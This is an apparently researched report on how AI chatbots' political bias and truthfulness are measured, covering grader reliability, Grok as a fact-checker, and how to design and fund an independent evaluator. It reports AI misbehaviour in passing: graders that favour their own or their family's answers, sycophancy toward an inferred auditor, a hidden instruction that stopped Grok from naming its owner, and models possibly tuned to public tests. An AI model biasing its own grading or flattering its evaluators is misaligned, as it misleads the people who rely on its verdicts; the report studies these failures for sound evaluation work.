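**Length and task.** The Post limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, while the Swedish texts could run to several hundred. Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time, so the limit didn't force a model to take one side. But GPT may give only its single best answer under that limit and include the other side when it has the space of an essay.

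The Post's labels were "left" and "right", while the Swedish labels recorded only whether a text supported the proposal. A model that supported every proposal, from a wealth tax to lower income tax, would get many "only pro" grades without leaning left or right. The neutral requests may also have invited support. The paper's example is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". GPT often wrote balanced texts even when the wording leaned one way, which makes its balance more impressive.

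The researchers adapted their method from IssueBench, an American study that found all its models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Sweden, all six models were nearest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. A position that counts as left-wing in the United States may be near the middle in Sweden, which could explain why models look less partisan there, but not why GPT's texts were balanced.

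The party comparison is also flawed, because a model can score closest to a party without sharing its views. Bruinsma and colleagues scored parties at −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal and measured how far a model's average was from each party. A model that wrote only neutral text would score 0, so its distance would be 1 from a party with a mild position and 2 from one with a strong position. It would be closest to the party with the fewest strong positions, whatever that party believed. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) should therefore not reassure readers much about GPT, whose distances to the eight parties ranged only from 1.52 to 1.78.

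To find out which explanation is right, someone could give both GPT versions the same questions in English and Swedish, with and without the 30-word limit. That takes only eight sets of answers. If the version explains the difference, GPT-5.5 will be one-sided in all four of its sets.

Other studies also show how much the method matters. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss voter questionnaire and found them closest to the left. But when the models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, most of the leading ones were closest to centrist parties. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of them, so it may have remembered the results. Grok voted no on 45, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, so a test made up mostly of conservative proposals would have made it look left-wing.

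Researchers in Denmark asked models to take positions on statements from election quizzes and concluded that chatbots are too biased for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Answers can also vary by language. Notes from Poland's *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish, finds academic study* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave more conservative answers in Polish than in Swedish.

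The Post and the Swedish team tested models that knew nothing about the user. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian study in which all 21 models shifted toward the user's bias. A conservative and a liberal with long chat histories may therefore each see a slant that neither test would detect.

### The missing agreement study

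Lim could compare PolitiFact with the Post's fact-checkers because both had rated some of the same statements. The main tests of AI have published no comparable set of shared questions, though they cover some of the same models. The Post, Just Facts and ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of election answers in ten American states, all tested GPT-5.5. All three also tested Grok 4.3, as did the Swedish team.

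The tests don't share questions, so we can only compare how they rank the chatbots. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed each factual test. For the first row, we subtracted the failure rates in Euronews (2025) from 100%, and for the third, we combined the two halves of the Just Facts test. A dash means we have no figure to compare.

| Test | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
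| **NewsGuard, August 2025:** didn't repeat a false claim | 60 | 90 | 83 | – |
| **Forum AI, May 2026:** accurate on news questions | 91 | 59 | 75 | 57 |
| **Just Facts, August 2026:** correct on multiple choice | 81 | 84 | 81 | 80 |
| **Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026:** correct and current on voting | about 90 | about 67 | – | – |

Claude comes first in two tests and far behind ChatGPT in the other two. All four results could be right, because NewsGuard tests whether a chatbot resists false claims, which rewards caution, while Forum AI and the voting study require correct, current details. NewsGuard's figures are also much older, and companies have changed their models since. Rankings of so few chatbots are even less informative because four chatbots can finish in only 24 orders, so agreement or disagreement between rankings could be due to chance.

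The judges agree more on how Grok's slant compares with that of other models. Just Facts found Grok more prone to right-wing falsehoods than its rivals. Statement reports that Forum AI's experts found that Grok tended to lean right while the other three models leaned left. The Post got more right-leaning answers from Grok than from any other model, including an exclusively right-leaning one on transgender rights. In the Swedish study, Grok opposed a third legal gender, which the other models tended to support, and took a harder line on migration and crime.

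A conservative research group, a newspaper, a panel of experts and a Swedish university all placed Grok to the right of its rivals. They have few biases in common, so their agreement is good evidence. They disagree about where Grok sits relative to the political center. The Post found that even Grok gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones, while Forum AI placed it on the right. These placements depend on where each judge put the center, which doesn't have to be decided to compare two models on the same questions.

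To properly measure how much the judges agree, researchers would need to collect a few hundred answers from named model versions on a single day, remove the models' names, and have NewsGuard, Forum AI, Just Facts and a newspaper score the same answers separately. They could then calculate raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, with separate results for facts, sources and slant.

Second, one judge would score answers to all four organisations' questions. If the chatbots' ranking changed with the questions, the choice of questions would explain at least part of today's conflicting results.

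If AI judges resemble fact-checkers, they will agree on plain falsehoods and disagree on answers that are partly true or leave something out. The researchers would have to choose in advance how to match the judges' scales, since Amazeen and Lim got very different results partly because they divided their scales at different points. They should also avoid counting the same judge twice, since NewsGuard was NPR's partner in one test and supplied the source ratings for the Stanford study.

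The Post has put its code and supplementary analysis online. Just Facts has released its questions, its answer key and the chatbots' 400 answers, so Forum AI's experts could rescore those answers without a new test.

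## Can an AI system be the judge?

Experts can rescore 400 answers, but an evaluator that tests every major chatbot each month needs many thousands of verdicts. AI systems already produce that many. On X, anyone can ask Grok whether a post is true, and it replies in public. In an evaluation, one model scores another's answers, and readers usually see only the totals. People need to accept a public chatbot's answers, whereas a grader's verdicts mainly need to match those a careful person would give.

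### "Is this true?"

X users asked Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, for 1,671,841 fact-checks in English between February and September 2025 (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, *@Grok Is This True?*, 2026). In a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on all subjects, 17.8 percent of requests were to verify something (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, *Asking Grok*, 2026). Grok's replies usually reached few people.

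Grok's advantage is speed. Wack and Warren put its median reply time at 59 seconds. On posts that also received a community note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Its accuracy is less impressive. Renault and colleagues found that, on 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. Wack and Warren report that in a later version of the study, with 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

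Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced, agreed with a professional fact-checker about as closely as a second professional did. Relying on a chatbot could still be riskier, because it may repeat its mistake to everyone who asks, whereas fact-checkers who err on different posts can correct each other.

The two chatbots gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts that both checked, and opposite ratings (one "true", one "false") to 13.6 percent. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third, much as human fact-checkers do over the middle of a rating scale.

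Comparisons with Community Notes need care, because an accurate post can still mislead. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that of the posts that notes called misleading, the chatbots rated 21 to 28 percent as true. Some of these may not be real conflicts. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4 percent of the notes addressed the central claim's framing, context or details rather than the claim itself.

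AI systems are particularly weak on breaking news. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months of questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, many of them about fake or mislabelled images. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the products most people use. Using those channels may have made their chatbots look worse, but Renault and colleagues found that the developer versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public one.

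Several chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact published its articles, often by citing them. Grok has also cited the fact-checking organisation Factnameh, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). A chatbot that repeats a fact-checker's article doesn't provide an independent check. Chatbots may also drive away the people whose work they rely on. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes research by Zhou and Hou, who estimated that Community Notes lost contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok arrived on X.

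Readers can't easily check Grok's answers either. Only 30.4 percent of the answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checking professionals, who wanted automated verdicts to show the reasoning, cite specific evidence and note any gaps.

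### Who asks, and who accepts the answer

People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. As with Community Notes, the choice of posts could explain part of the difference in ratings, but it is striking that Grok shows the same pattern even though Republicans prefer it.

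In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from chatbots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' reactions split by party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

People often accept a correction even from a chatbot that leans the other way. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker built from the same model, GPT-5.1. Each had different political instructions and a different list of news sites to search. In two experiments with 705 Americans, both versions shifted trust in headlines toward their verdicts. A chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines from the other side, where a politically distant chatbot raised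 trust less.

People also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an older experiment, found that ChatGPT identified 90 percent of false headlines. Its fact-checks still did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. This was partly because of ChatGPT's mistakes, since people believed true headlines less when it mislabelled them as false.

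An accusation of bias can make a chatbot less persuasive, even without evidence that the chatbot is wrong. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28 percent smaller change. The warning reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, and it made people argue more. Most participants who saw no warning had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, so politicians who attack AI as partisan could still influence many people.

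### Does the label "AI" narrow the trust gap?

Researchers test the effect of a fact-check's label by showing people similar fact-checks and changing only the credited source. In *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, Moon and Kahlor (2025) used false partisan posts about climate change, nuclear energy and COVID-19, followed by a fact-check credited to either human scientists or AI. According to the University of Florida's *Don’t Believe Everything You Read Online*, people discounted unwelcome fact-checks less when they were credited to AI.

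An earlier experiment with 645 Americans, which the Institute for Public Relations summarises, compared human experts, AI, a crowd, and experts working with AI. People trusted the human experts most overall. But the University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* reports that AI and the crowd made people less likely to reject a correction that helped the other party.

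Both experiments measured a bias that Democrats and Republicans share, and a label could reduce it while leaving the trust gap between the parties as wide as before. The evidence on the gap itself is mixed:

- **Republicans only.** Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed Republicans fictional posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. AI labels reduced engagement with the false ones, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. The experiment had no Democrats to compare them with.
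- **Both sides.** University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes experiments with 370 people in the United States and Britain. AI labels outperformed human ones mainly among progressives, and conservatives reacted about the same to both.
- **Perceived bias.** In three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found that knowing about AI's involvement didn't weaken fact-checks. In some cases it made Republicans see less bias in them.

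The AI label can also make a source less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, two groups talked to the same chatbot, but one group thought it was a person. Compared with a control group, confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by about 14 points in that group and by about 8 points in the group that knew it was AI.

People's general views of machines may explain some of these conflicts. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that trust depended on whether people saw machines as objective and precise or as lacking human judgment.

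The label sometimes makes an unwelcome verdict easier to accept, but it doesn't reliably narrow the gap between the parties. Americans also rate an algorithm's right to decide below that of any human jury. The benefit may not last if people come to associate particular chatbots with a party, as they already seem to do with Grok.

### How one model grades another

A model grader usually works in five steps. The first four examples below come from a medical test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026).

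1. **Question.** The evaluator chooses what to ask. Here it was 620 questions from practising doctors.
2. **Answer.** The models under test reply, in this case eight of them.
3. **Rubric.** Written criteria tell the grader what to look for, such as accuracy, completeness and the quality of sources.
4. **Score.** The grader reads the question, answer and rubric, and returns a score. These graders gave 0 to 5 points on each criterion and also ranked the eight unnamed answers.
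5. **Human check.** People score a sample without seeing the grader's scores, and the evaluator measures agreement. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international conflicts, two people did this for 50 pairs of answers.

In a test of truthfulness, the rubric can include the correct answer, which makes grading much easier. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, 15 models did poorly at predicting PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims without the answer, but did better when given curated evidence. Some of their errors probably reflect the six-step scale, since human fact-checkers also disagree over ratings on it.

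### Graders that favour their own

Ansari and colleagues had each of the eight models rank all the answers, including its own. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did, and all eight favoured themselves. The graders didn't know which model had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced the bias, so hiding names does not remove it.

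Models also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four older open families pick the better of two answers, neither of which they had written. The table shows how often two of the families won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family | Win rate with its own family's grader | Average win rate with the other three graders | Favouritism (points) |
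|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| **Yi** | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

After accounting for answer quality, graders from all four families favour their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity seems to explain much of this, since text from a grader's own family is more predictable to it. Simply comparing how Qwen's grader rates Qwen with how it rates the other families would put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, but only because Qwen writes better answers.

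The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the graders picked a different winner 55.4 percent of the time.

Not every AI grader favours models from its own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of such favouritism. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tested political neutrality, a model from the company Cohere rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than other graders did, while Gemini rated its own 0.45 points less even-handed. The Gemini result is mildly reassuring about the Swedish study of slant, which used one Gemini model to grade another (though the versions may differ), but less so about OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of AI models to score their own products for bias.

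### Graders with a political tilt

*PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three graders (a Grok, a GPT and a Claude model) one clearly left-leaning text, one clearly right-leaning text and one balanced text. Positive scores meant left-leaning, and the averages were 50 for the left-leaning text, −62 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. If the third text was balanced, the graders misplaced the centre. But calling it balanced was also a judgment, and a sceptic could say that the graders had correctly detected a left slant.

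The three graders agreed closely across the test, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. As with human fact-checkers, agreement can come from a shared bias. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models' answers with opinion polls. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, every model was closer to Democrats at least 75 percent of the time. Using graders from several companies should reduce favouritism toward any one company, but it may do little about a political bias they all share.

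A model whose opinions lean left can still grade facts correctly, especially if it has an answer key. Political lean matters most when the rubric calls for judgments such as "balanced" or "misleading".

### The circularity argument

How could an evaluator know that its grader is right? *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, argues that people who use AI to identify misinformation face a vicious circle. Applied to a grader, the argument runs as follows:

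1. An evaluator should rely on a grader only if it has good reason to think the grader's verdicts are right.
2. To get that reason, it must compare the grader's verdicts with correct ones.
3. To know which verdicts are correct, it needs a method that doesn't depend on the grader.
4. If it has such a method, it doesn't need the grader. If it has none, it can't make the comparison.
5. The grader is therefore either unnecessary or unjustified.

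The fourth premise is the weakest, because a good method can take too much work to use every time. Suppose a grader gives 30,000 verdicts, and a panel of people with different politics researches 300 of them chosen at random. If the panel finds 15 errors in this 1 percent sample, the grader's error rate across all 30,000 verdicts is probably between 3 and 8 percent.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* replies that testers can check only a small sample, and that a system may be less competent outside that sample. A random sample does support conclusions about the whole set it came from, however large. But those conclusions don't extend to next year's questions or a new version of the grader. A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in politics. If only 18 of the 300 verdicts concern disputed political questions and the panel finds no errors among them, the error rate on such questions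 could still be as high as 15 percent. The panel needs a separate, larger sample of verdicts on those questions.

A harder problem is that the panel may disagree. Two researchers who compared 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues agreed on only 266, with a kappa of 0.48. A check that uses only those 266 pairs doesn't measure how the grader does on the other third, which is probably the hardest. Using settled science instead has a similar weakness, because experts tend to settle the easier questions first.

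When a politically balanced panel agrees, neither side's bias can easily explain its verdict. The panel can still be wrong, but people can read its reasons and challenge them. Spot checks therefore avoid the circularity on questions where the panel can agree on an answer from the evidence. Where the panel stays divided, spot checks can't measure the grader's error rate, and the grader's verdict has no more authority than any other opinion.

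### A judge with an owner

Even a grader that passes every check can change the next day. He et al. turned one model into two opposing fact-checkers without retraining it, and users followed both. The owner of a popular chatbot could make the same kind of change and influence millions of people at once. A newspaper owner can also pressure a fact-checking desk, but the journalists would know and could resign or tell the public.

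xAI shows that this is a practical risk. He and colleagues describe Grok as a chatbot explicitly configured to be "not woke". Its praise of Hitler in July 2025 came within days of an update. Grok has also contradicted Musk, so its owner doesn't control every answer. But users had to discover for themselves the earlier change that kept it from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation, and a subtler one might have gone unnoticed.

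An evaluator that rents its grader from an AI company has the same weakness, and the weakness is worse if the evaluator also tests that company's products. The company could update the grader between rounds of testing, which might change a chatbot's score even though its answers stayed the same. The evaluator can prevent this by running a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers, but the copy keeps whatever biases its maker trained into it.

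## How should an evaluator of AI truthfulness be built?

A reliable grader doesn't help much if the questions are slanted or half the country rejects the answer key. Whoever builds an evaluator has to choose what to test, who decides the right answers, how much to depend on developers and who pays. Nobody has tested a complete design, so the evidence for each choice comes from fact-checkers, crowd systems and surveys, most of them American.

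### Which questions get a truth score

Professional fact-checkers nearly always agree about plain falsehoods but often disagree about claims in the middle of the truth scale. This favours an evaluator that rates political answers for truth only when the evidence settles the question, over one that rates every answer. The evaluator can still test a model on other questions, but it should score something other than truth.

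| Kind of question | Example | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled fact** | When does voter registration close in Ohio? | Whether the answer is correct |
| **Disputed evidence** | Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment? | Whether the answer reports the main findings and how far researchers disagree |
| **Value judgment** | Should Congress raise the minimum wage? | Whether the model treats matching requests from each side alike |

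Before seeing any answers, reviewers would write down what a fair summary of disputed evidence must contain. On the minimum wage, they might require a summary to mention that studies disagree about job losses and that the size of the increase matters. A model would fail if its summary said economists had settled the question either way.

Under the narrower choice, the evaluator gives no truth score on many of the questions people argue about most. The sorting will also come under pressure, since a party that dislikes a fact can call it disputed. The evaluator should therefore sort questions by the state of the evidence and ignore opinion polls. A question counts as settled if reviewers can name the records or studies that answer it and can find no comparably strong evidence to the contrary.

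Careful wording can move a question into the settled group, as it did for NewsGuard's question about Chinese flights to Iran. Evans and colleagues want truthfulness rules to stop egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to conform. Leaving many questions unscored for truth fits that aim.

### Drawing the questions

Staff can write the questions, as NewsGuard and Just Facts do, but critics will suspect them of bias. Questions from users are more realistic, but they can be lopsided too. On X, for example, users from both parties ask chatbots to check posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats.

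A better rule for choosing questions would have conservative and liberal groups each nominate the same number, then add a random sample of questions that people have actually asked. The evaluator would publish the rule in advance and draw the final list at random. To show that it hadn't redrawn the list until it liked the result, it could base the draw on a number nobody controls, such as the result of a future state lottery.

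Mirrored pairs make the two sides easier to compare. The Cato Institute's count of political killings in the United States from 1975 to 2025 provides one:

- **A falsehood that flatters the right:** by Cato's count, left-wing attackers killed more people than right-wing attackers did.
- **A falsehood that flatters the left:** by Cato's count, right-wing attackers killed more people than attackers of any other kind did.

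Both statements are false according to the same count, in which right-wing killings are well above left-wing ones but far below Islamist ones. Critics therefore can't blame a difference in the results on the choice of source. One statement may still be harder to reject than the other, so the evaluator can test the pairs on well-informed people from both parties and drop the lopsided ones.

Models can learn a public test, so part of it has to stay hidden. According to a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain their aims and methods clearly but withhold some material, partly to keep test data from contaminating later models. It otherwise favours as much openness as possible, so that others can judge an evaluation's limits and repeat it where feasible.

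Critics can't inspect hidden questions, so hiding them brings back the suspicion that publishing a list was meant to remove. The evaluator can reduce this suspicion by letting reviewers from both sides read the hidden questions in confidence. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test and the file itself afterwards, so anyone can confirm that the questions didn't change in between.

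The evaluator should use each hidden question for only one round, because every question to a commercial chatbot passes through its developer's computers and is then no longer secret. If a model does much better on the public half than on the hidden half, its developer may have tuned it to the test. The evaluator needs about 430 questions in each half to detect a difference between a 5 percent error rate on public questions and a 10 percent error rate on hidden ones.

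The evaluator should test the whole product, including its web search, because that is what voters use, and it should record the version and date. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, points out that a weaker model can beat a stronger one if the software around it is better, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

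### Who decides the right answers

In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, Forum AI argues for using named specialists rather than a crowd of raters. It says specialists can tell whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations fairly presents the competing arguments, while the typical rater can't. It also says specialists are harder to pressure quietly because they have public reputations to protect. Forum AI wants varied viewpoints but warns that insisting on a perfect partisan balance can make it harder to find independent thinkers.

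Forum AI uses expert panels itself, so it has an interest in this argument. Forum AI is right that hard questions need people who know the subject. Its objection to counting panelists by party is weaker, because an unbalanced panel of excellent specialists could be right every time and still convince only half the country. In the jury experiments, Republicans seemed to object more to who the experts were than to expertise itself.

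A panel can have both expertise and balance if every member must first qualify as a specialist. Suppose conservative organisations nominate two of its six members and liberal organisations nominate another two. The evaluator draws the last two by lot from a list of specialists, after each side has struck out the names it objects to. The members research each question alone, so that they don't copy one another, and then discuss it and vote.

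An answer enters the main key if at least five of the six members accept it, so every answer there has the support of at least one nominee from each side. Members who disagree write a dissent, which the evaluator publishes with the answer.

This arrangement lets a party's two nominees veto an inconvenient fact by rejecting it together. As with cross-party ratings, deleting the question would reward the party that rejected the most facts. The evaluator should instead report a separate score for split questions, using the majority's answer where there is one.

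Publishing each member's voting record would also discourage vetoes. If a member rejected 60 of 200 answers that embarrassed their own side but only 4 of 200 that embarrassed the other, readers would notice the pattern and could read the dissents to see whether it was justified. Panels should vote before they see any chatbot's answers, so that nobody can reject a fact to protect a model they favour. Because these measures expose vetoes without preventing them, determined nominees could still remove many answers from the main score.

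Panels are also expensive. If six people each spend half an hour on each of 1,960 questions, they work 5,880 hours, which costs $588,000 at $100 an hour. Later rounds cost less if the evaluator replaces only the hidden half. But answers in the public half also need review dates, because Evans and colleagues warn that an official method of deciding truth can accidentally entrench mistaken beliefs.

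### Verdicts, appeals and corrections

For settled facts, an evaluator needs only three verdicts: correct, wrong and declined. Counting refusals separately avoids rewarding guesses. The evaluator can also flag errors that could do serious harm, such as a wrong voting deadline. Under these three verdicts, a correct answer in a misleading context would still be marked correct, so a panel should review a sample of "correct" answers for important omissions and publish the results separately.

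Software can apply the finished key to thousands of answers if people check a random sample, with extra checks on political questions. The evaluator should also give a few hundred questions to a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's work. Readers could then use the two panels' raw agreement and Cohen's kappa to judge how much the key depends on who sat on the panel.

Meta sent publishers who disputed a rating back to the fact-checker that had given it. An evaluator should send appeals to people who had no part in the original verdict and publish the outcome. To avoid being flooded with complaints, as the fact-checkers' network was, it can require each appeal to present new evidence or identify a specific error in the reasoning.

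Appeals can make a developer's score less accurate even when every appeal is decided correctly. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,764 verdicts and 36 are mistaken, 18 in the developer's favour and 18 against it. The mistakes cancel out, so the developer's measured error rate is correct. The developer will appeal only the 18 that hurt it, and if it wins them all, its measured error rate will fall about one percentage point below the true figure. The evaluator should therefore recheck a random sample of the verdicts that favoured the developer whenever it hears appeals, to estimate how many of them were mistaken.

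When a panel changes an answer in the key, the evaluator should date the correction, rescore every model and keep the old version visible. PolitiFact did something similar when it withdrew its verdict on the origin of COVID-19.

### How much to depend on developers

An evaluator of truthfulness needs less help from developers than an evaluator of safety does, because it mostly judges answers that anyone with an ordinary account can get. But developers still have some control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and cites calls for a legal "safe harbour" to protect them.

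Access inside a company would let the evaluator confirm that the public gets the version it tested and look for hidden instructions like the one users discovered in Grok. It might also provide evidence about honesty. Two recent sets of agreements on safety show what terms an evaluator might get, and the same terms would matter in a review of truthfulness.

In October 2026 Anthropic let six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, work in its offices. In November OpenAI announced similar but narrower pilots with METR and three other organisations, including Transluce and Apollo Research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its pilot in detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

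| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Veto** | Anthropic has none over METR's findings | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it for predefined kinds of sensitive information, and decides what fits them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
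| **Explaining the gaps** | METR can disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material | Both can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask its assessors to delay publication. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, and Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Researchers told NPR that these arrangements fell well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

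An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but unable to show readers the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the predefined categories.

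A British parliamentary committee later asked for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic formally had more power over an earlier METR review. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the company could veto that review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. As evaluators get deeper access, they will learn more of what a company has reason to hide.

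A truthfulness evaluator can avoid most of this problem by writing two separate reports. The main report would cover released products, and the evaluator would not let the developer veto or redact it, since a chatbot's answer to a voter isn't a trade secret. The developer could have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out factual mistakes before publication. A second, optional report would cover internal material under terms like METR's.

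If a developer refused to cooperate, the evaluator could still publish the first report but not the second. The evaluator should not let developers approve its panel members, because a company could use that power to keep out critics from one party. Developers have a better reason to screen the people who will handle confidential files, but those people don't have to be panel members.

### Who should pay

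Each source of money gives somebody influence over the evaluator.

| Source | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Fees from the developer under test** | Quick to arrange | The developer chooses its judge and can replace it |
| **Pooled levy on developers** | No developer picks or pays its own judge | Whoever runs the pool gains power |
| **Philanthropy** | Independent of developers | Donors can leave and have politics of their own |
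| **Buyers of AI systems** | They need accurate results | A few large buyers can dominate, and results may end up behind a paywall |

Developers now choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which warns that this "issuer-pays" model has failed before. In the best-known failure, before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them.

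Anthropic acknowledges the problem but hasn't solved it. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and agreed to fund the work directly, though it said pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence among the things an evaluator needs.

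*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compulsory fee, set by rule and paid into a pooled fund. A third party would manage the fund, and neither developers nor evaluators would govern it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a pooled fund, but would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring its founding members together to start it. That would be faster than waiting for a law, but the fund would be less independent of developers.

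A trust alone isn't enough to make an evaluator independent of its funder. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust but tops it up periodically, so the board still depends on Meta's willingness to pay. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a better model. It takes money from both the American government and the motor industry, and separate committees choose and review its research independently of the sponsors. A sponsor could still withdraw its funding, but it would have trouble buying a particular result.

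A compulsory levy also gives the government a way to punish an evaluator it dislikes, and the NewsGuard dispute shows this danger is real. A law could set the formula for several years and send the money to an administrator outside government, though a later Congress could repeal the law.

The best long-term funding arrangement is probably a pooled levy for the core tests, with buyers paying for extras such as tests in specialist fields. Until then, foundations with opposing politics could contribute equal amounts. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, so the evaluator would need reserves for ordinary costs and legal fees.

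The evaluator should also refuse work that helps developers improve the models it tests. Forum AI describes its expert panel as a source of training signal for AI. This training may make chatbots better, but an evaluator that contributes to it and then tests the results is partly judging its own work. A model trained on its experts' preferences may also score well simply for matching them.

### A test from start to finish

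Suppose an evaluator suspects that a chatbot accepts 8 percent of falsehoods that flatter one side and 12 percent of those that flatter the other. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The number of questions it needs on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.08 and p₂ = 0.12:

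n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.1056) / 0.0016 = 878, or about 880 per side

Smaller gaps require many more questions.

| Error rates to tell apart | Questions needed per side |
|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | about 255 |
| 8% and 12% | about 880 |
| 8% and 10% | about 3,200 |

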